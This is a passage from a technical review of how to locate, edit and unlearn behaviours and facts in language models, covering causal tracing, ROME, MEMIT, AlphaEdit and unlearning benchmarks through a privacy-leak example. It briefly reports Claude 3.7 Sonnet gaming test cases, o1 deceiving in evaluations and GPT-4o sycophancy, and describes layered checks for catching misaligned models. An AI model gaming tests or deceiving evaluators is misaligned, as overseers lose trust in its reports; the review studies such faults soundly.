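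Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to repair one kind of failure at a time, such as deception or privacy violations. An agent proposes a training method, and an evaluator scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks that present the failure in different ways. The evaluator rejects any method that clearly harms general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. A further benchmark, which the agent never sees, tests whether the repair carries over to new cases. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of failure studied, and the rules don't require the agent to locate the failure inside the network. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't argue that locating it is useless.

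Others give behavioural evidence a large role without rejecting interpretability. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes "putting up bumpers", which means building many largely independent checks so that developers can notice a misaligned model and correct course. These checks include audits of the network's internals, adversarial testing and monitoring after release. *Alignment is not solved* argues that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". All the faults it describes in earlier models are visible in behaviour, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of gaming test cases and o1's high rates of deception in evaluations.

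### How sharing can spread a correction

For an engineer who repairs behaviour through training, shared structure may even be an advantage, because a correction reaches new cases only through overlap. Adding a third person to the worked example with two weights shows how far a correction spreads. The stranger's request was (1, 0), the customer's was (0.6, 0.8), and a score above 0 means that the assistant withholds the address. The third person is a man posing as a courier, and his request, (0.9, 0.44), resembles both of the others. The engineer has never seen the courier's request. The table shows how the same four repairs affect all three people.

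| Change to the weights | Stranger (must be above 0) | Courier (must be above 0) | Customer (must be below 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1.12 | −1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| (2, −1.5) | 1 | 0.02 | −1 |
| (2, −0.3) | 1 | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| (1.2, 0) | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.28 |

The change (2, 0) stops the false courier because his request overlaps with the stranger's. If the two requests had been perpendicular, the change would not have affected him, and the engineer would have needed a new repair for every disguise. But (2, 0) also refuses the customer. The repair that leaves her score unchanged, (2, −1.5), barely stops the courier, and the smallest repair, (1.2, 0), doesn't stop him. Of the four, only (2, −0.3) stops the courier by a comfortable margin and still serves the customer, though her margin is very narrow.

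A network that stored every constraint, or every case of a constraint, in isolation would therefore be easier to edit but harder to correct across many cases. But shared storage can spread faults as well as corrections. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu deliberately trained models to give bad advice in one field, such as finance, the models began to misbehave on unrelated questions.

### Violations that nobody tests for

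Behavioural repair has a serious weakness, because tests cover only what someone thought to test. Goodfire describes the usual cycle of training, evaluating and adjusting as "hoping that our evaluations catch everything we care about". OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation to train GPT-4o against. Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their claim to failures that researchers have already characterised well, and found that optimising for a single benchmark didn't produce a repair that generalised.

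Even a relevant test can miss leaks. If an assistant leaks nothing in 300 independent trials, the engineer can be 95% confident that its leak rate is below about 1%, because a model that leaked 1% of the time would pass with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At a million requests a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 leaks daily. The calculation also holds only for requests like those in the trials, which may not have included the false courier.

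Looking inside the network doesn't fully solve this problem. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and set of test texts. An engineer who finds a "privacy direction" using requests for addresses still has to check whether it also responds to requests for medical records. But a correct internal explanation can suggest which untested requests will fail.

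### Where the three views part

Critics of flattening, defenders of separability and advocates of behavioural repair disagree on five points that experiments can address.

The two cases differ on whether anyone can find where a network stores a constraint. A failed search doesn't settle this, because the engineer may have looked for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello. Simple probes of its activations could tell black pieces from white with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers instead probed for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. Finding a feature settles the question only if changing that feature also changes the model's behaviour.

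A second dispute is whether a change affects only its target. Defenders of separability expect that it can, if engineers get the geometry right. Critics of flattening expect it to spread, and advocates of behavioural repair want it to spread to related cases but no further. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) measures the overlap between two behaviours' directions separately from how steering one behaviour affects the other, so researchers can test whether the overlap predicts the effect.

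When a repair damages other behaviour, entanglement may not be the cause. The update may have been too large, the training examples may have taught the assistant to refuse everybody, or the two norms may conflict wherever they are stored. The case against flattening holds only if the damage increases with the amount of sharing when the rest of the repair stays the same.

It is also unclear whether results on facts carry over to constraints. Much of the work on locating and editing knowledge concerns facts such as a country's capital, which have a definite subject and a short answer, whereas a privacy constraint applies to countless requests and can be broken in many ways. Even facts differ in how models represent them. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for country and capital, which often occur together in text, but not for company and chief executive, which occur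 together less often.

The last dispute is about the drawbacks of separation. Critics of flattening are willing to build and maintain extra components so that people can inspect and revise the constraints. But if shared structure helps corrections spread, separation would also limit that spread, which is a less obvious drawback. An insurance company that put privacy in its own component might fix a leak there without making the assistant any more careful with other secrets, such as passwords.

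## Can the place where a behaviour is stored be found?

Researchers have mostly tested this on facts, which ought to be easier to locate than constraints. Even for facts, the results are mixed.

### Tracing a fact through the network

A language model processes a sentence as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. A network with L layers therefore produces a grid of T × L internal states for a sentence of T tokens. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates how much information about the answer each state holds.

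*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. The experimenter runs the model on the intact sentence and saves every internal state. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. She adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", and runs the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
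3. She runs the noisy sentence once more, but at one position and layer she overwrites the state with the one she saved from the intact run. The remaining layers compute as usual, and she notes how far the probability returns.

She repeats the third run for every position and layer. The result for each is

tracing effect = p(answer | noisy subject, one state restored) − p(answer | noisy subject)

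Dividing the effect by the total drop in probability gives a fraction, where 0 means the restored state made no difference and 1 means it returned the probability to its original value. If restoring one state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.5, the fraction would be (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54. In practice, experimenters restore several neighbouring layers together, and Hase and colleagues used five in their main tests.

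The average effect over many facts is largest in the early to middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues therefore designed their editing method, ROME, to make a small change to one matrix in one of those layers. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

An average is a poor guide to any single fact. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one separately. Many appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method edit. Some traced to layers 1 to 3 and others to layers 16 to 20.

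If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best at the layer where tracing finds the fact. To test this, Hase and colleagues used ROME to replace each correct answer with a false one, at nine layers in turn. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

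ROME's edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with reworded prompts, a second model, a second set of facts and a different way of locating them, and when they replaced ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of the chosen layers. These checks were needed because nearly all the scores in the first result were above 96%, which left little variation for tracing to predict. They also changed the task to test whether location matters more for erasing a fact than for overwriting it, and found that it didn't. Across all the tasks and editing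 methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most on an artificial task that copied the tracing procedure, where the edited model had to give the right answer to a noisy sentence.

Hase and colleagues propose that tracing shows where the network carries information about the answer while it computes, whereas editing depends on where a change would alter the answer. Each layer adds to what earlier layers have passed on, so a change at one layer can override information that arrived at another, just as an insurance clerk can correct an address that a colleague copied wrongly into a file at an earlier desk. They state their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test it, and they admit that it would be surprising, because swapping a network's layers around usually breaks the network.

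This result means that an engineer can change what a model says about a fact without first finding where the model stores it. It also means that a successful change is weaker evidence about location than it seems. Many researchers had checked a supposed location by altering it and seeing the behaviour change. If the same alteration works nearly everywhere, that check can't show that they found the right place.

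The same problem seems to arise in unlearning. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues, 2025) and Hase and colleagues' paper as evidence that success does not causally depend on changing the weights that localisation methods pick out.

### Choosing components by what they do

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide for edits. In their tests, edits based on it and similar methods often did no better than updating the whole model. But they attribute this to the kind of localisation used, which looks only at how each component affects the final answer, rather than to localisation in general.

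On this account, recalling a fact takes at least two stages. First, some MLP layers retrieve stored information about the subject and add it to the internal representation. Other components then extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence and put it into the required form. Methods that trace the output tend to select these extraction components because they act most directly on the answer. Editing them may change one form of the answer but leave the fact in the network, where a differently worded question can still retrieve it.

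Guo and colleagues therefore looked for the lookup layers. For a set of athletes and their sports, they trained a probe on the activations after each layer and chose the MLP layers where the probe's accuracy at naming the sport rose sharply. The answers in a second set of facts were too varied for such a probe, so they first identified the extraction components and then searched for the MLP layers that influenced the answer through them.

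They fine-tuned only the chosen components in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, replacing the answers for 16 or 64 athletes or facts. Extra terms in the training objective favoured keeping the model's other facts and general language ability. For comparison, they trained components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen at random, and the whole model. The lookup, output-tracing and random choices had the same number of trainable weights.

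When Guo and colleagues asked about the edited athletes in multiple-choice form, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer more often than models edited at any other choice of components, by a margin of more than 40%. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining brought back as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited by output tracing, which suggests why those answers were easier to recover.

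The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether an edit worked on the original prompt. Location mattered little for that. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it mattered a good deal for whether an edit still worked after the prompt was reworded or the model was trained further, which are two of the tests a repair has to pass.

This advantage has limits. The retraining figures come from one task, because on the others the models relearned either too easily or hardly at all, regardless of which components had been trained. When Guo and colleagues tried to change the sport of every basketball player (or every baseball or football player) to golf, most ways of choosing components did about equally well. Finding the lookup layers also required manual analysis that built on earlier studies of how models recall facts. An engineer who wanted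 to repair a privacy leak this way would first need a comparable account of what makes the assistant withhold an address.

### A model whose storage location is known

Nobody knew where the models in these experiments had stored the facts, so the researchers could not check whether the locations they found were correct. Comparing one localisation method with another would only show whether the two agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance where the information would be stored.

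The researchers took 1,200 invented people, each with details such as an e-mail address, a birth city, a phone number and a driver's licence number, and divided them into six groups. They excluded the network's embeddings, normalisation layers and last two blocks, then assigned each group a random 5% of the remaining weights, with no overlap between groups. During further training of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, text about a person could update only the weights assigned to that person's group. Ordinary text could update all the weights, which kept the models' general abilities roughly intact.

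The 5% was close to a minimum. When Boglioni and colleagues allowed each group only 1% or 2% of the eligible weights, neither model memorised the details well enough for the experiment.

They then briefly trained the last two layers to answer questions and kept people whose details the models could reproduce. For each kind of detail, the forget set contained 100 people from three of the groups and the retain set 100 from the other three. The test compared four methods:

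- SimNPO trains the model to make the answers in the forget set less likely, and is free to change weights anywhere.
- AlphaEdit calculates changes to a few MLP layers that earlier tracing studies had suggested.
- MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the network where the forget and retain sets call for different changes, and updates only those parts.
- OracleGrad is told the true location and may change only the weights there. It uses a simple objective that raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

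To measure how precisely each method targeted the true location, Boglioni and colleagues gave every weight a score, such as how far the method moved it or how much of the original change the method reversed. They summarised the scores as an AUC, the area under a curve of correct hits against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the true location scores higher than a randomly chosen weight outside it. Suppose two weights inside moved by 0.9 and 0.4, and three outside moved by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs, five have the larger movement inside, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Boglioni and colleagues calculated several kinds of score for each method and reported the highest AUC, so the comparison is as favourable as possible to every method.

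The table gives the results for e-mail addresses. The two middle columns show what percentage of the tokens in the correct answer the model still got right. This should be low for the forget set and high for the retain set. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

| Model and method | AUC | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.1 |
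| 1B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| 1B, SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −1.8 |
| 1B, OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.2 |
| 7B, AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 |
| 7B, MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |
| 7B, SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8 | 100.0 | −28.8 |
| 7B, OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |

SimNPO removed most of the e-mail addresses from the smaller model, though it barely targeted the weights that held them. Its AUC was 0.515, meaning that a weight inside the location ranked above one outside it 51.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. SimNPO also badly damaged other knowledge in the larger model, lowering its MMLU score by 25 to 31 points depending on which detail was being removed. OracleGrad never lowered that model's score by more than 1.5 points.

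The results for the larger model also show how little a test of outputs can reveal about location. MemFlex matched the oracle on every measure in the table except AUC, where it was at chance. But the two differed on a further measure, the probability of the answers that were supposed to be kept. MemFlex had driven this almost to zero, even though each correct token was still the most probable one.

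Boglioni and colleagues then tried to recover the deleted addresses. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions about other people it had memorised, and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had their address leaked at least once in 200 attempts. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked the addresses of a large share of the forget set. SimNPO leaked fewer, and OracleGrad leaked the fewest. This supports Guo and colleagues' view that removal lasts when it targets the right place.

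The advantage of knowing the location largely disappeared for numerical details. SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did, despite an AUC of about 0.515. For phone numbers in the larger model, MemFlex leaked nobody's details, which Boglioni and colleagues leave unexplained. The oracle was also worse than SimNPO at forgetting phone numbers in the first place. In the larger model, it left 11.0% of the tokens correct, compared with 1.1% for SimNPO.

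It is also hard to tell how much of the oracle's success came from changing the right weights. OracleGrad and SimNPO have different training objectives as well as different limits on which weights they can change, and training fewer weights may itself limit side effects. Restricting the oracle to an equal number of wrong weights would separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

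Boglioni and colleagues also chose the location artificially, scattering each group's details over random weights, whereas ordinary training may concentrate a fact in a few layers or spread it through the whole network. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose among whole components, so they are poorly suited to finding randomly scattered weights, but they were no more precise when Boglioni and colleagues looked only inside the components the methods had edited. The researchers accept that some knowledge may have no compact location, in which case no oracle could exist. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, which is the idea behind a design method called gradient routing.

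The test was also easier than a real request. The forget and retain sets always covered different kinds of data, such as licence numbers to forget and e-mail addresses to keep, because some methods worked poorly when both covered the same kind. An insurance company would usually have to delete one customer's address and keep another's.

For the argument about compression, the experiment's most important feature may be that it deliberately stored the details to forget and the details to keep in different weights. The three practical methods still missed the target, and overlap between the two sets of personal data can't explain that failure. Some sharing remained, because the weights that held personal details also served ordinary language. But critics of flattening can't treat a failed search as proof that items share storage, because these searches failed even though the two sets of personal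 details were stored separately.

### Maps that go out of date

Suppose an engineer does find the right place. She still has to train the model, and training may move what she found.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed this movement in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. They studied circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. They measured how much interfering with each connection changed the output, and added up the changes in these effects during fine-tuning. The circuits moved substantially, even for a task about gendered pronouns that the model already performed with more than 85% accuracy. Connections involving attention moved more than those involving MLPs.

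To see whether this matters in practice, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its ability to answer science questions. In one version they trained only the 800 components they had identified as most important. In another they trained 800 chosen at random, with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. Both versions did better than training everything, but locating the components gave no substantial advantage over random choice, so the benefit apparently came from training fewer components.

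Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the map showed where arithmetic was at the start of training, so freezing everything else also froze components that arithmetic would have come to use. Two further tests fit this explanation. A larger circuit, which is more likely to include those components, beat a random choice. So did a circuit extracted after ordinary fine-tuning and then used to guide a fresh run from the start. The second method isn't much use to a developer, who would have to finish fine-tuning once to find out which components to train.

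The problem seems milder for factual knowledge, which depends more on the MLPs, which change more slowly. Chen and colleagues removed hazardous biological knowledge from a model and, separately, its ability to continue a repeated pattern. In the table, higher scores are better.

| What the model should lose | Components trained | Forgetting | Other ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological knowledge | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
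| Biological knowledge | Random choice | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biological knowledge | Located first | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Pattern skill | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Pattern skill | Random choice | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Pattern skill | Located first | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Locating the components first improved forgetting by 0.020 over choosing them at random for the biological knowledge, but by only 0.003 for the skill. Chen and colleagues conclude that success with facts has given the whole approach an "illusion of effectiveness". The larger gain for knowledge supports them, but even that gain is small.

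A map of activations can also go out of date. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to information a model already has when further training no longer rewards its use. They distinguish three outcomes: the network may erase the information, keep it but stop basing decisions on it (rerouting), or keep and use it while giving it a smaller share of the variation in its activations (rescaling).

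Researchers trained small four-layer networks on artificial sequences for which they could calculate exactly what an ideal predictor should know at each point. They then trained the networks further with a reward that depended on only part of that knowledge. In some runs they added an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour.

With an anchor of moderate strength, the networks kept the unrewarded information and continued to use it, but the part of the activations that represented it turned by 20 to 77 degrees. A single direction that turned by 77 degrees would have a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with its original position. Li and colleagues' original probe failed on these networks, so anyone relying on it would have reported that the training had erased the information. A new probe fitted to the trained network recovered the information intact.

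Intervening along the old directions was also less effective. Swapping the old part of the activations between two inputs transferred 78% to 88% of the difference in the network's decisions, compared with 94% to 97% for the newly fitted part. An engineer who kept steering along the old directions would still see an effect, and so might not notice that the directions had moved.

A fresh probe can mislead in the opposite way. After supervised fine-tuning without an anchor, the part of the unrewarded information that helps predict the next token was still 98% as readable as before, but the network's decisions responded to the unrewarded information only 15% as strongly as before.

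Whether an engineer finds stored information also depends on how much effort goes into the search. Li and colleagues froze their trained networks and measured how long a new linear readout took to learn the neglected information. It took 154 to 244 steps on the original networks. Where the information's share of the variation had become very small, 2,000 steps were not enough, although a more exact probe could still read it. The networks actually lost information only in a stress test that applied strong, prolonged pressure to shrink the weights, and then only information that neither the reward nor next-token prediction required.

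Li and colleagues also examined released language models of up to 4 billion weights and found that the same kind of information generally stayed readable after post-training. They showed that the old probe failed in the small networks only, so it is uncertain how often large assistants re-encode information this strongly. Refitting a probe takes little work, however. If the insurance company's probe for detecting requests for personal data stops responding after an update, the engineer should refit it before concluding that the assistant has lost the distinction. She also needs to intervene on the newly fitted directions to check whether the assistant's refusals still depend on them.

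### Knowing an address and withholding it

For facts, the evidence suggests that standard methods often fail to identify the weights an engineer should change. Her changes tend to last longer when she knows the right place, or at least the right stage of the computation. Either way, she may have to search again after the next round of training.

None of these experiments measured a behavioural constraint. Boglioni and colleagues come closest in subject because they worked with personal data, but they tested whether a model could still produce an address, not whether it would withhold one when it should. Deleting a customer's address would stop the insurance assistant from leaking it to her former husband, but it would also stop the assistant from telling her which address the company has on file. The fault lies in how the assistant determines who may have the address, and an engineer could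 know which weights store the address without knowing where the assistant determines this.

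## Does changing one item disturb others? Evidence from model editing

Model editing tests fairly directly whether one item can change without affecting others. The engineer calculates each change to the weights, so she can predict what else it will alter and then check that prediction against the edited model.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

ROME, the editing method used in several of the localisation experiments, treats part of an MLP layer as a memory (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). The first half of the layer turns the internal state at a token into a long list of numbers, the key k. The second half, a matrix W, multiplies the key to produce a value v, which the layer adds to the model's internal representation. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value supplies information about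 it, such as its city.

Suppose an engineer wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME takes three steps.

1. It finds the key k\* by running the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averaging the keys at the last token.
2. It finds a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris". The search adjusts the layer's output and leaves the weights alone. It also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
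3. It changes the matrix so that k\* now produces v\*:

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys of everything else the layer stores. C captures which directions those keys use most, and the engineer estimates it from Wikipedia text. The numerator is the gap between the value she wants and the value the layer gives now. The denominator scales the change so that k\* produces exactly v\*. The change is called rank-one because it is one column multiplied by one row.

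Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, calculates

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where Δ is the change to the matrix, K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, R holds the gaps between their wanted and current values, and C₀ is C with a weight that sets how much the old knowledge counts. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME has to reach each new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8.

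Researchers usually test these methods on CounterFact, a collection of statements with false replacements. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation applies the same test to reworded prompts. Specificity is the percentage of questions about similar subjects, such as other landmarks, for which the correct answer is still more probable than the false one. After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J at once, efficacy was 98.9%, generalisation 88.6% and specificity 73.7%. Specificity had been 83.5% before the edits, so the model got about one in ten more of the questions about similar subjects wrong. ROME, which has to insert facts one at a time, started to degrade at 32 edits.

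### Why an edit reaches other keys

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, work out what the formula does to a fact that nobody meant to change. Call its key kj. Before the edit, the layer gives it the value Wkj. Afterwards it gives

W′kj = Wkj + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀkj

Putting in the expression for Λ shows how far the value has moved:

change in the value of j = p(k\*, kj) · (v\* − Wk\*)

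p(k\*, kj) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀkj / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The bystander's value shifts by p times the change in the edited value, so it stays the same if p is 0 and receives the whole change if p is 1. This fraction plays the same role as the overlap in the two-constraint example, except that Hu and colleagues measure it after whitening, a rescaling that makes the keys vary equally in every direction.

The rescaling can make a large difference. Suppose the layer's keys are typically three times as large along the first axis as along the second, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and the engineer edits the key (1, 1). Without C in the formula, a bystander at (1, 0) would receive half of the change. With C it receives a tenth, because the edit mostly avoids the direction in which other keys are largest. The effect isn't symmetrical, since editing (1, 0) would pass the whole change on to (1, 1).

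Over a series of n edits, the contributions add up:

total change in the value of j = sum over i from 1 to n of p(ki, kj) · δi

where ki is the key of edit i and δi is the gap that this edit closed. If fact j was itself edited, only the later edits count, so the earliest edits suffer the most interference.

Hu and colleagues say that this interference accumulates linearly and tends to infinity. That holds if the contributions all point the same way. Suppose each p is 0.02 and each gap has length 1. After 1,000 edits in the same direction, the bystander has moved by 20, twenty times as far as a deliberate edit would move it. If the signs and directions vary at random, the contributions partly cancel and the typical total is 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.6. The measured values of p average about zero, which suggests that much of the interference does cancel. The total still has no upper limit,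 but it grows much more slowly than linearly.

### Overlap in real models

Hu and colleagues calculated p for every pair of 128 facts from CounterFact, in every layer of eleven models from GPT2-Small to Llama 2 13B. They found some overlap in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, with a long tail of pairs that overlapped heavily. After whitening, the angles between keys were concentrated around 90 degrees.

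Larger models seemed to store facts more separately. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, the distribution's kurtosis tended to rise with model size. Kurtosis is high when most values cluster near the centre and a few lie very far out, and Hu and colleagues interpreted higher kurtosis as less superposition. Kurtosis is an awkward measure here because a long tail also raises it, and the tail contains the pairs that an edit disturbs most. A single edit with p = 0.95 moves a bystander further than forty edits with p = 0.02, even if all forty push the same way. Hu and colleagues also found that some heavily overlapping pairs persisted as the models grew.

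One such pair is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Their overlap in the first layer was above 0.95 in four models and reached 1.00 in GPT-J. According to Hu and colleagues, editing that layer to make Mayakovsky's native language French would also make Bukovsky's French. They think such pairs overlap because the facts are closely related. But "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also reached 1.00, and the names in each pair have similar endings. In GPT-J, the first MLP receives only the token at its own position. If the keys come from the last token of each name, as in ROME, two names that end in the same token would have identical keys in that layer, whatever they referred to. The most striking examples may therefore be weak evidence about the middle layers, where engineers usually edit.

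Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long series of edits fail. Their evidence is the derivation and the overlaps they measured in unedited models. They would also need to show that edits do more damage to facts with more overlap.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested a similar prediction. They ran each model on two facts, recorded its internal state at the last subject token in one middle layer, and measured how similar the two states were in direction. They then edited one fact and measured how far the model's output on the other shifted. The experiment covered three models, five editing methods and 1,000 pairs of facts per model. The rank correlation between similarity and the size of the shift ranged from about 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

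Baser and colleagues also tried gradient similarity, which *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) had used to study how edits spread. This measure compares the two facts' gradients over all the weights, much as the bracket in the earlier formula for shared updates does. Its correlations were lower, between 0.31 and 0.69, so one layer's activations give a better forecast with less computation.

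These correlations have two weaknesses. Baser and colleagues chose pairs with a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation. They also measured how much the output shifted, so a harmless change in confidence counts the same as a wrong answer. Even so, the results support Hu and colleagues' account of where the damage falls, and the pattern held for every editing method tested, including one designed to prevent interference.

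### Editing only where preserved facts are absent

That method is AlphaEdit, which scored no better than chance at finding planted personal data in an earlier experiment but has a different purpose here. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict each edit to directions that the preserved facts don't use. Let K₀ hold the keys of those facts. AlphaEdit builds a projection matrix P that removes from any change Δ the part that would act on them, so that

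(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The preserved keys then produce exactly the values they produced before, however large the edit. In the two-constraint example, the same projection gives (2, −1.5), the repair that left the customer's score unchanged. The full update is

Δ = R K₁ᵀP (KpKpᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kp holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to protect, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small.

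The guarantee is weaker in practice. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the layer has dimensions. If those keys used every direction, P would be zero and no edit would be possible. The keys use some directions heavily and others barely, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as free when the keys' strength along it falls below a small threshold. A preserved fact whose key slightly uses such a direction can still change, and the guarantee does not cover facts outside the sample.

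The table shows the scores on CounterFact, as percentages, after 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

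AlphaEdit outperforms MEMIT on every measure, but specificity on Llama 3 still falls by more than 21 points. The projection protects the average Wikipedia fact better than it protects the edited fact's close neighbours, whose keys are most likely to overlap with the edited fact's key.

On six language tasks testing general abilities, Llama 3 performed about as well after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits as before, while the scores of models edited by other methods were approaching zero after 2,000. Fang and colleagues also added the projection to three existing methods, which raised their editing scores by 28% on average and their general abilities by 43%. Because only the projection changed, this supports the claim that overlap causes some of the damage more strongly than a correlation would. But the projection also removes part of each update, and a smaller update would probably do less damage anyway.

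### Thousands of edits

A company that keeps an assistant for years would edit it one fault at a time, as it found them. In an early test of such sequential editing, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time. The model's answers about neighbouring facts got steadily worse. It also forgot earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

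*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores and then extended the test to 10,000 edits. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact as a percentage.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |

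Efficacy compares only two answers, so a model choosing at random would score 50%. All four models had fallen to that level at 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the free directions had run out, but GPT-J's return to 97.8% is hard to reconcile with this. They leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

Llama 3 8B's general abilities declined steadily after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions had fallen from over 0.8 to below 0.1. GPT-J and GPT2-XL did not collapse in this way, but their scores were much lower to begin with. AlphaEdit also failed almost completely on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to differences in architecture. In Gemma 2, for example, a normalisation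 step after the MLP may rescale the edit in a way that AlphaEdit's formula doesn't account for.

Other researchers report a breakdown after fewer edits. In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), the general abilities of models edited with AlphaEdit, MEMIT and two other methods fell almost to zero within about 4,000 edits. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that most existing methods decline catastrophically beyond 5,000. Both papers propose a rival method, whereas Suresh and Hariharan had none to promote. Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge that other batch sizes or another order of edits might have given them a different threshold.

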